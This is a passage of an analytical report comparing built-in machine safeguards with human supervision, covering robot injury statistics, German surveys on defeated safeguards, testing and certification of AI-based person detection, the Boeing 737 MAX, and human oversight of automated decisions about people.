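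The maintenance figure still suggests that maintenance is more dangerous than other work with robots. If maintenance takes up a tenth of the hours people spend working with robots, and 59% of deaths occur in that time, an hour of maintenance is about 13 times as deadly as an hour of other work. This fits the view that fences and light curtains protect people well during production but much less well when someone has to go inside the guarded area. But the evidence is weak, because nobody recorded the hours and maintenance would bring people closer to the robot with or without a fence.

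Older research suggests the same. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, maintenance, testing or setup.

One death that American investigators examined shows that a safeguard can be present and still fail to protect someone. In 1984 the operator of a die-casting machine entered a robot's work area without switching off the power, and the robot crushed him against a fixed pole. The US public health agency CDC (1985) concluded that the barrier probably worked better against accidental entry than deliberate entry. It also found that neither the operator nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised the danger from the pole. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, the man had 15 years of experience in die casting and had completed a week of robot training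 three weeks earlier. A scanner that detects people inside the work area would probably have protected him better than another week of training.

The other death involved a driverless forklift at a water bottling company in Washington State. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* explains that the vehicle had sensors designed to stop it when something was in its path and keep it still until the obstruction was gone. A worker was trying to remove debris from the vehicle when it started moving again and crushed him. For another type of robot, the same investigators suggested that employers consider a spotter to assist the operator, so they saw some value in human watchers.

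For traditional industrial robots, Layne advises keeping people out of guarded areas and using lockout during non-routine work. In a lockout, workers cut the power and padlock the switch so that nobody can restore power while they are inside. The padlock works without anyone's attention, but only if a person remembers to fit it, so lockout has features of both built-in safeguards and supervision.

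Non-fatal injuries are more common. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that American employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The study did not examine the robots' operating conditions in detail, so it provides little evidence about maintenance. The researchers recommend guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, a plausible recommendation given the number of finger amputations. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

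All these injury counts include cases where safeguards or supervision failed, but not cases where they prevented an injury. If a light curtain stops a robot arm or a supervisor shouts a warning in time, nobody gets hurt and no case enters the statistics.

The number of deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, so deaths per robot probably fell. Better safeguards may be one reason, but newer robots may also break down less often and so need fewer people inside the cell.

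The figures are also getting old. Layne's count ends in 2017, but NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety research, still cites it in *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), a page it updated in October 2026.

### Twenty years of injury claims in Ohio

The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison comes from an insurance database. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims for injuries involving robots. Most were fairly minor, and 85% involved a week or less off work. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%.

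Claims from manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. The study suggests that new robot safety standards, published between 2006 and 2016, may have contributed to the fall. That is possible, but the study has no comparison group and no data on how many robots Ohio's factories were using or how many people worked near them. The last year was also unusual, because the pandemic interrupted production in many factories. Even if the standards were shown to reduce claims, this would not show what the safeguards alone had done, because the standards also cover risk assessment.

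The study also recorded whether the robot was in a cage:

| Robot's surroundings | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caged | 150 | 14% |
| Uncaged | 336 | 31% |
| Unknown | 590 | 55% |

The claims don't show whether cages more than halve the risk, because the share of robots that had cages is unknown. If 80 of every 100 robots were caged, the uncaged ones caused about nine times as many claims per robot, but if only 20 were, the caged ones caused nearly twice as many. More than half of the claims also lack information on whether the robot was caged.

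Many of the injuries had little to do with safeguards. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as from lifting robot parts or loading workpieces, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In 202 cases the robot had no power. Neither a light curtain nor a supervisor with a stop button does much to prevent a back strain from carrying a gripper. In one case a wheel of a driverless vehicle ran over a worker's hand as they reached under it for a safety switch.

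The Ohio figures don't show that robots designed to share a space with people are more dangerous than caged ones. Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of claims as collaborative, but they based this on the robot's application and included work such as welding, assembly and material handling. The claims also go back to 2001, when few factories had robots designed to work alongside people.

Mobile robots account for 6% of the Ohio claims, compared with 30% of the severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues found. Part of the gap may exist because the severe accidents are more recent and warehouses have bought many driverless vehicles. Collisions with heavy vehicles may also tend to cause severe injuries.

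Protection that depends on people's knowledge of a machine may fail temporary workers. Suresh and colleagues point out that these workers often don't know the workplace and may have had too little safety training. Of the 158 claims from the service sector, 114 came from temporary employment agencies, and most of those workers had been placed in factories. A fence protects temporary workers from their first day, even if they don't yet know the machine.

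### When robots take over dangerous work

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, studied whether injuries fall when companies adopt robots. They used injury records from American workplaces between 2005 and 2011, with about 446,000 yearly observations. Because they did not know which workplaces had robots, they estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots by combining its 1990 mix of industries with the national growth of robots in each industry. To separate the effect of robots from local economic conditions, they also used robot adoption in nine European countries as a measure of technical progress.

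An increase of one standard deviation in robots (1.34 per 1,000 workers) reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, or 16% of the average. The true effect could plausibly lie between 0.5 and 1.8. The reduction was larger in manufacturing, at 1.75 injuries. But injuries serious enough to keep people off work did not change significantly.

The fall probably did not continue an earlier trend, because injuries had not fallen faster between 1996 and 2001 in the areas that gained more robots after 2005. Gihleb and colleagues think injuries fell mainly because robots took over physically demanding tasks. In areas with more robots, a smaller share of people worked in the most physically demanding jobs.

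*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found a different pattern in warehouses, where robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) defines severe injuries as those that make people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties but not to absence.

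| | Injuries that keep people off work | Less severe injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Gihleb and colleagues, American workplaces | No significant change | Fell |
| Burtch and colleagues, Amazon warehouses | Fell by 40% | Rose by 77% |

The two results are nearly opposite, probably because the robots changed the remaining work in different ways. The warehouse robots spared people long walks and heavy lifting but left them with faster and more repetitive work. Burtch and colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those in robotic warehouses described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick items at two to three times the rate expected elsewhere. The increase in minor injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

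Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a minor one. Suppose a warehouse has 2 severe and 4 minor injuries per 100 workers a year. The changes that Burtch and colleagues found would bring this to 1.2 severe and about 7.1 minor injuries. Total harm would fall only if a severe injury were nearly four times as bad as a minor one.

A coalition of American unions reached a less favourable result. According to OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, the coalition found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites. The results probably differ partly because the coalition's serious injuries appear to include those that put people on lighter duties, which Burtch and colleagues count as non-severe. The coalition also compared the sites in a single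 year, so the difference in injury rates could have other causes, such as the size of the sites or the goods they handle.

None of these studies measures the effect of safeguards. When a robot starts lifting parts out of a press, the worker who used to do it no longer risks a crushed hand or a strained back. That benefit is the same whether a light curtain surrounds the robot or a supervisor watches it. Researchers would have to keep the robot and change only the protection to measure what the light curtain contributes.

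The studies offer some support for safety engineers' broader claim that removing a hazard protects people without requiring anyone's attention. However, the warehouse results show that a design that removes one hazard can make another worse. A supervisor watching for collisions would not notice gradual damage to a colleague's wrist.

### When people defeat the safeguards

A safeguard protects nobody if someone has taped down its switch or removed it. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006), a study by German accident insurers, reports estimates of how common this is from 940 people connected with the metalworking industry, about two thirds of them safety specialists or inspectors. On average, they thought nearly 37% of protective devices on machines were defeated permanently or some of the time. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a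 lower figure, but still just under a third.

Respondents gave saving time as a reason for defeating safeguards in 22% of answers, time or performance pressure in 14%, and higher output in 7%. The researchers also collected details of 202 actual cases, where possible by talking to the operators. Most of the machines were not old, with 58% dating from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. DGUV reported that in some cases the machine's supplier had explained how to defeat the safeguard and even provided the tools.

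DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a newer survey, gives a lower figure. Its 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated between 2020 and 2022 that safeguards were defeated on 27% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17%. The lower figure does not prove that the problem has shrunk, because the newer survey covers many industries and counts machines, while the older one covers metalworking and counts devices. In wood and metal processing, the newer estimate is 40%. Still, 57% of respondents believed that defeating had become less common over the previous ten years, while 19% believed it had become more common.

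The type of safeguard makes a large difference:

| Safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as a gate with an interlock | 45% |
| Fixed guards, such as a fence | 32% |
| Protective devices, such as a light barrier | 15% |

DGUV attributes this to protective devices getting in the way less. People most often defeat safeguards to clear faults (63% of respondents), to set up or adjust the machine (52%) or to repair it (51%). Many of the people in Layne's study died doing these kinds of work. A technician doing such work often needs to see the machine move, and has a strong reason to disable the gate switch if the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do this. DGUV warns that people don't always undo the change afterwards, so a safeguard disabled for a rare repair may remain disabled during normal production.

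In the earlier example, a supervisor missed four of 4,000 entries into the danger zone each year, while a light curtain failed dangerously about once in 250 years. But if one in ten such cells ran with its safeguard permanently disabled, the average would be 400 unprotected entries per cell each year, a hundred times as many as the supervisor missed. The real share of light curtains that are disabled is probably much lower, and the supervisor was very attentive. Even so, the chance that somebody switches a safeguard off can matter far more than the chance that its electronics fail.

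The number of injuries caused by tampering with safeguards is uncertain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 a year in Germany, some of them fatal. When Apfeld and colleagues did their research, official accident statistics did not record tampering as a cause. Their respondents attributed nearly a quarter of work accidents to it, a share that seems high. In the newer survey, 26% of respondents knew of at least one such accident in a company they worked for or supervised.

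These figures show how much every safeguard depends on people, but a supervisor depends on the same people and the same management. In the newer survey, 51% of respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere, and 37% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 18% elsewhere. An employer that lets workers tape down a gate switch to save time may also distract the supervisor with a second job. An accident that happens after the switch is taped down is weak evidence for relying more on human attention, because the worker had no other protection at that point.

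The surveys support giving people the task of finding and removing the reasons for tampering. Respondents thought the most helpful measures would be safeguards that can tell people from machinery or detect tampering (72%) and a clear commitment by management (67%).

These are respondents' opinions and estimates, not inspection results. The organisers recruited partly through trade fairs and social media, so people who already worried about tampering may have been more likely to answer. DGUV considers the 2006 study the only systematic investigation of the subject so far.

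### What a fair comparison would look like

The existing evidence differs in how close it comes to the question:

| Evidence | How directly it bears on the question | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| German surveys by Apfeld and colleagues and DGUV | Partly: they estimate how often safeguards are out of action | Inspections, and matching figures for supervisors |
| Ohio claims (Suresh and colleagues) | Weakly: claims fell as safety standards developed | A comparison group, and the number of robots and workers |
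| Deaths and severe injuries (Layne; Sanders and colleagues) | Weakly: they show where protection failed | The cases in which protection worked |
| Robot adoption (Gihleb and colleagues; Burtch and colleagues) | Hardly at all: they measure the effect of replacing dangerous work | Any information on how companies protected people from the robots |

Replacing factories' light curtains with supervisors for a study would be unethical. But a trial could leave all required safeguards in place and test what each kind of extra protection adds. It could randomly assign robot cells to four groups. The first would stay as it is, the second would get an additional safeguard, such as a scanner that detects people inside the cell, the third would get an additional person to watch, and the fourth would get both. The fourth group matters because a supervisor may pay less attention when a scanner is also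 there.

Injuries would be too rare to serve as the main outcome. Suppose one cell in a hundred has an injury each year, and an extra safeguard halves that risk. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 5,000 years of operation in each group, for instance 1,000 cells over five years. They could instead count how often a person comes closer to a moving arm than the required separation distance. If this happens about ten times a year in a typical cell, a one-year trial might need only a few dozen cells per group. Separate cameras would have to do the counting, because a scanner cannot record the people it fails to detect.

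The researchers should keep a cell in its original group even if workers disable the scanner or the supervisor is called away. If those cells were excluded, the trial would measure how well each arrangement works in theory, and the German surveys suggest that practice can be very different. The trial should also record how much time people spend near the arm, since a measure can appear to work only because production slows down. The Amazon warehouses show why the results should also include minor injuries and the pace of work.

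A fair test would also compare arrangements that cost about the same over the life of the machine, because a supervisor's wages recur every year, while most of a scanner's cost comes at the start.

A company with several plants could use its own records to study an older safeguard, such as a light curtain on a press. If it installs the curtains at different times, it can compare the change in injuries at each plant that has them with the change at plants still waiting for them. This would show how the curtains affect injuries, but not how well supervision would have worked instead.

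Comparisons of safeguards with supervision should report results for production and maintenance separately. A scanner may prevent most close approaches while a robot arm is running normally, but be switched off when a technician enters the arm's work area to teach it a new movement. A colleague whose only job is to stand at the emergency stop might then protect the technician better than the scanner.

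## What changes when the safeguard is itself an AI system

The case for built-in safety rests largely on components as simple as the laser scanner that guards a robot cell. The scanner measures distances and keeps the arm stopped if it detects something that should not be there, whether a technician or a cardboard box, so it does not have to recognise people. A camera with a learned model has a harder task, because it must work out from an image whether a person is present.

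### Failure without a fault

A light curtain relies on the simple physical fact that a body blocks light. Engineers can list nearly every way it can fail and predict what each fault would do. If a light source burns out, the receiver registers an interrupted beam and the arm stops, which interrupts production but hurts nobody. If a relay sticks and the stop signal never reaches the brakes, somebody could get hurt, so engineers fit two relays and test them automatically. The failure rate estimates behind the performance levels depend on such lists.

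Nobody can draw up a similar list for a learned model, because nobody wrote its rules. Developers show it labelled images, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. According to ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a model is incorrect if its training data leaves out important cases. Adding more data may not help, since many examples of common situations can lead the model to neglect rare but real ones. If a camera's model is trained mostly on images of people standing in good light, it may miss a technician kneeling in a dim corner, even when the lens, cable and processor all work.

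Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. Every copy of the model will tend to miss the kneeling technician. Adding a second copy therefore helps little, although a second gate switch protects people well when the first one sticks. If two detectors each miss one person in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If they run the same model on nearly the same view, both miss close to one in 100. The second detector has to work differently, for example by measuring distance.

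Engineers cannot tell by inspecting an AI model which small differences between images will matter, and no two images from a factory are quite alike. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) blames an assumption in older car safety standards that the same input always produces the same output. That explains only part of the problem, because a model that has stopped learning usually does give the same answer for the same image.

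Designers also have to set the probability of a person at which the arm stops. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis by Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), separates the model's output, which is a probability, from the rule that turns it into an action. With a threshold of 10%, the camera will miss fewer people than with a threshold of 50%, but it will also stop the arm more often for coats and shadows, which gives workers a reason to switch the camera off.

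Simple sensors have blind spots too. Many mobile robots use laser scanners that cover a single horizontal plane, so they can miss someone leaning in above it. A good camera model might catch that person and could let the arm keep working when a box goes by. The scanner's advantage is that engineers know where its blind spot is and can cover it with a second scanner.

### Three million hours

If engineers cannot calculate a detector's failure rate from its parts, they can try to measure it. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then

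*e*^(−*rT*)

To support a failure rate below *r* with 95% confidence, the test must run long enough that a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives *rT* ≈ 3, where *T* is the test length in hours, so the test needs about 3/*r* hours.

| Failure rate to support | Hours needed without a failure | One machine running continuously | 1,000 machines running 4,000 hours a year each |
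|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | About 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 9 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 7.5 years |

The second row is the weak end of performance level d, and the third is the weak end of level e. A single failure during the test raises the required amount of testing from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*.

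The first row is close to a figure from the car industry. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said autonomous driving may have at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. A planned international standard led by China and the United States would divide that allowance among a car's AI subsystems. Testing could verify such a limit, but it is 100 times looser than the least strict limit for level d. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since not every incident is a dangerous failure.

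Hours are also a poor unit for a detector, because it cannot miss anybody in an empty cell. Encounters with people are a better unit, and the same rule applies to them. Showing that a camera misses fewer than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 representative encounters without a miss.

Existing tests are much smaller. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) describes how a German certification body checks cameras for excavators and similar machines. A test person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall takes up at least 20 positions in the open, standing or kneeling, and 10 partly hidden behind an object such as a pillar, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. The system must detect the person and give a warning every time. It must also ignore a cylinder about the height of a crouching person, even one in high-visibility colours.

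Testing every combination of the required positions, postures and outfits takes roughly 150 trials. Even if these were a random sample of real encounters, a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above about 2%. At 4,000 encounters a year, a 2% miss rate would mean 80 missed people. The trials are not a random sample, because the machine stands still, the light is between 50 and 80,000 lux, and there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. The test also doesn't require anyone to lie on the ground. These limits are reasonable for a system that warns a driver who is also looking, but the test would be weak evidence that a camera could replace the driver's attention.

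### What fleets and simulation can contribute

A large fleet can accumulate hours quickly, but the people around it need protection in the meantime. One solution is to run the camera alongside a light curtain that stops the arm, without letting the camera control anything. Engineers then count how often the curtain detected someone whom the camera missed. This makes the camera's misses harmless and, just as importantly, records them. Without the curtain, there would probably be no record of a person who walked past a moving arm undetected and unhurt.

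A fleet's operating hours are useful only if they include the conditions that cause trouble. Hours from a thousand robot cells in brightly lit factories are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a loading bay at dusk. Earlier models of Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, had worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, according to company figures reported in Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler*. If there were no dangerous failures in that time, the record would support a dangerous failure rate below about one in 22,000 hours. But physical barriers separated those robots from employees, and the new Digit 5 is meant to work without them, so the earlier hours are weak evidence of how well it will detect people.

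A software update may enable the model to detect the kneeling technician it used to miss but cause it to miss someone else, so engineers cannot simply combine the old and new versions' operating hours as evidence of safety. ISO/IEC's technical report warns that a model that keeps learning in use gradually drifts from the behaviour engineers tested.

Simulation lets testers choose the difficult cases instead of waiting for them. Suppose a camera misses 1 in 100,000 people who walk upright but 1 in 20 who kneel, and that 1 person in 100 near the arm is kneeling. Overall, it misses about 1 person in 2,000, and nearly all of those it misses are kneeling. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen people would have a 60% chance of finding no misses. A test with 100 kneeling people would find at least one miss more than 99% of the time. A computer can easily produce those 100 images, and thousands more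 with different clothing, lighting and obstacles.

However, as with the errors planted to test recruiters, testers can include only problems they already suspect, and the results are useful only if simulated images cause the same mistakes as real ones. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, an assumption that is in doubt for a learned detector. B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety* reports that the sensor maker Sick already uses virtual models of its sensors in a simulator by the chip company Nvidia. Such models can narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but only tests with real sensors can show how much remains. Simulation is therefore much better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare.

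The testing company TÜV SÜD acknowledges that there are still few established ways to turn tests of AI systems into evidence for certification. It has partnered with QuantPi, whose software puts confidence limits on an AI system's measured performance without access to the model's internals. These limits are better than an accuracy figure alone, but they apply only to the kinds of situation in the test, and TÜV SÜD says the places where mobile robots work are difficult to model and test in full.

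### Letting a simple system limit a complex one

The usual remedy is to let the AI system do the work and have a simpler system limit the damage it can do. In the robot cell, a learned model might plan how the arm picks up parts, while a separate safety controller reads the speed and position of each joint and cuts the power if the arm moves faster than 0.25 metres per second or leaves a permitted space. The controller would only compare a few measurements with fixed limits, however the model planned the movement, so engineers could verify it by established methods. If the limits were right, the arm would not hurt anyone even if the model often planned bad movements.

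Safe speed limits reduce productivity. A one-metre movement takes half a second at 2 metres per second and four seconds at 0.25. Manufacturers therefore want the arm to slow down only when someone is near, so the safety controller needs data on people's positions. If a learned camera model supplies that data, the safety function has the same weakness it was supposed to guard against.

The evidence the camera needs depends on whether it can reduce protection or only add to it. Suppose a laser scanner stops the arm whenever anything comes within two metres. If the camera can only order additional stops, the scanner still protects anyone the camera misses. But if the camera can make the arm ignore the scanner when it identifies an object as a box, a mistake removes the protection altogether. Such a camera needs the same quality of evidence as the scanner it overrules.

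This dependence remains even when the two systems are separated on the computer. NVIDIA sells a robotics platform that can run safety-critical functions in a different virtual machine from the AI software and includes a safety processor with its own power supply and clock. This separation prevents a crash in the AI software from disabling the safety functions. But if the AI model runs normally and fails to detect a person, the safety functions will work as designed while using wrong information.

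*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that engineers can build a safety case around a verifiable monitor that detects an AI component's silent failures and triggers a safe state. If a model misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those misses, one person in 10,000 goes undetected. But somebody must verify the 90% figure by testing the monitor on a large collection of misses, including kinds that nobody planned for. A monitor also needs information that the model lacks or has ignored. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute, built one that looks for individual body parts, so an arm sticking out from behind a shelf can reveal a person the main detector has missed.

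Limits work best where stopping is safe. If a safety controller cuts the power to a robot arm, the brakes hold the arm where it is. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands on two legs, so if its power were cut, it might fall on the person the controller was meant to protect. Agility has designed it to move away, stop or sit down, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Controlled sitting is a far more complicated safety function than applying a brake.

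### The state of the standards

ISO/IEC's technical report, published in January 2024, describes methods and sets no requirements. It notes that established standards for safety functions do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls. It sorts AI technology by how well existing standards fit it and by how much its use affects safety. An AI system that estimates stopping distance from speed and load is easier to accept than one that recognises people, because engineers can check the estimates against known physics, while no formula describes what a person looks like in an image.

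Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 keeps the same division between AI inside a safety function and conventional protection around AI. Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. TÜV SÜD describes the series as still in development. The testing company SGS-TÜV Saar already advertises AI certification to TS 22440, but a certificate based on an unfinished document can't show that a product meets the final requirements. Nvidia, which sells safety hardware for robots, reports that it leads work on the series, which gives it some influence over what that hardware must do.

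Road vehicles have had a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since late 2024, but factory machines have no equivalent yet. Embedded Computing Design explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must define the conditions in which the AI works safely, show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving, and provide evidence of safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions.

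### Certified person detection in 2026

No company appears to have publicly announced a certified camera system in which a learned model alone detects people and stops an industrial machine at performance level d. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS wrote in a 2026 white paper that technical and legislative obstacles still prevented the use of AI in safety-critical environments. Their institute's camera system for people working alongside robots is a prototype, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*.

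The products that come closest to this differ in important ways:

- The Norwegian company Sonair announced a certified sensor in *Robotersicherheit wird dreidimensional* (2026). It detects people and obstacles in three dimensions with ultrasound and checks the space around a robot independently of cameras and AI. Sonair gives a dangerous failure rate below 0.00000015 per hour, according to Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*. Supporting that by testing alone would take 20 million hours.
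- Mantis Robotics (2026) obtained level d certification for the safety functions of a fast robot arm that works without a fence. The company advertises the arm's "Physical AI", but describes the detection as range-based and does not attribute it to a learned model.
- The German company LUIS does use deep learning, and says that its camera holds a certificate under German test principles for assistance systems. Those principles cover help for a driver, which is a lower bar than replacing one.
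- Digit 5 combines AI algorithms with several sensors and a separate safety controller. Agility's chief technology officer told TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that the company was still building the safety case. Early access is due in the first half of 2027.

Sonair also claims that no camera-and-AI system offers certified perception of this kind. Sonair sells a competing technology, but the Fraunhofer researchers, who are developing an AI camera, describe much the same situation.

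### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a simple automatic safeguard can give people more that they need to understand. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

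On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots, who had never heard of the system, tried to counter it. All 189 people on board died. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor MCAS used and landed safely. They did not know about MCAS either, so knowing about it was not strictly necessary, but the two flights show how much depended on the crew's diagnosis.

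Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement as a familiar kind of fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not included a false sensor reading. Such a reading also set off several other warnings at once, so pilots had to find the cause amid alarms that suggested other faults.

After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation authority reminded pilots how to cut power to the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. The reminder could not make up for the bad design. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves pilots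 enough control to counter it. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

MCAS was dangerous because it acted when it should not have, whereas a light curtain that does the same only stops the arm. Where no simple safe state exists, as in an aircraft or a car on a motorway, a false alarm can be as harmful as a missed hazard, and somebody must be able to recognise it and take over. A learned safeguard makes this harder. Investigators could trace the MCAS failure to one sensor and one rule, but when a camera model brakes for a shadow, there is no such rule to look up.

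People who have come to rely on a safeguard also need to understand how it can fail to act. The driver in the unions' forklift example in Social Europe needed to know that the automatic brake could miss a colleague. DGUV Test requires manufacturers to document a detection system's operating limits and to make it obvious to the operator when detection has stopped working. But when a model overlooks a kneeling person, the display still shows the system as working, so the driver can learn of that weakness only from someone who has tested for it.

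## Whether lessons from machines apply to decisions about people

A stopped robot arm delays production but injures nobody, so engineers can accept many unnecessary stops to prevent one accident. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or a visit from the police can rarely pause without harming someone.

### When stopping does harm

Suppose an AI system processes 50,000 housing benefit claims a month and sets aside the 2% it is unsure about. A thousand households then wait for money while their rent falls due. Refusing those claims would be worse, and paying all of them could leave some families owing the state money if a later check finds they weren't entitled.

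The least harmful fallback depends on what a person already has. If a family receives a benefit, the system can keep paying until an official has looked at the file, which is close to a safe state, whereas suspending the payment does immediate harm. One of the scandals that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues cite in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* involved an automated system that selected people for suspension and investigation of their childcare benefits.

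A bank has no safe fallback when deciding on a new loan. If it refuses, the applicant may lose a home, and if it approves, they may be left with a debt they cannot repay. An employer can hold an application for a while, but this amounts to a rejection once someone else has the job.

Machines and decisions about people also differ in who is harmed by an unnecessary stop. A factory loses output when a light curtain stops a robot arm too often, so it has good reason to fix the problem. If a benefits system stops too often, most of the harm falls on claimants, and the agency may hardly notice.

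### Disagreement about what counts as an error

People agree that a crushed finger is an injury, but they disagree about what makes a decision unfair. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi describe two technical definitions of fairness in *Better together?* (2025). Individual fairness requires that people with the same attributes receive similar predictions. Group fairness requires that groups, such as men and women, receive proportionally similar outcomes.

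The hiring tool can meet the first definition and fail the second. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have had a career break. The tool invites half of the applicants without a break and none of those with one, so it invites 45 men and 35 women. It treats career breaks the same way for men and women, but their invitation rates still differ by ten percentage points.

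A safety engineer can set a speed limit for the robot arm because everyone wants to avoid the same injury. Before anyone can build an equivalent limit into the hiring tool, someone has to choose a definition of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the provider's choice of definition would bind the deployer's overseers. If so, a recruiter who thought the tool unfair to women might have no grounds for overriding it. If not, two recruiters could correct the same tool in opposite directions.

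### Reasons and a second hearing

A worker protected by a light curtain doesn't need to challenge it, but a rejected claimant may want to know the reason and may have facts that the system lacks, such as that the missing payslips burned in a house fire. A built-in rule can take such facts into account only if its designers anticipated them.

European law gives people a role after an automated decision as well as before it. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) distinguishes three roles that laws often treat as one: overseeing a system, intervening when an automated decision has gone wrong, and reviewing a decision after a complaint. The GDPR provides for intervention in some automated decisions. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets a platform remove posts automatically but requires qualified staff to be involved in handling complaints. Such a review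 may not always undo the harm, according to the article. This is a particular worry with benefits, since a family may have lost its home by the time an official reinstates the payment.

A reviewer also needs to know what to look for. In a case about police automatically screening airline passenger data for possible criminals, the EU's Court of Justice said that member states must give the officers who review individual matches "clear and precise rules". Corrêa and colleagues cite this requirement as part of what makes human involvement meaningful.

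### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human review protects people from discrimination (Gaudeul et al., 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant solved as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also played a game in which they borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" model received neither.

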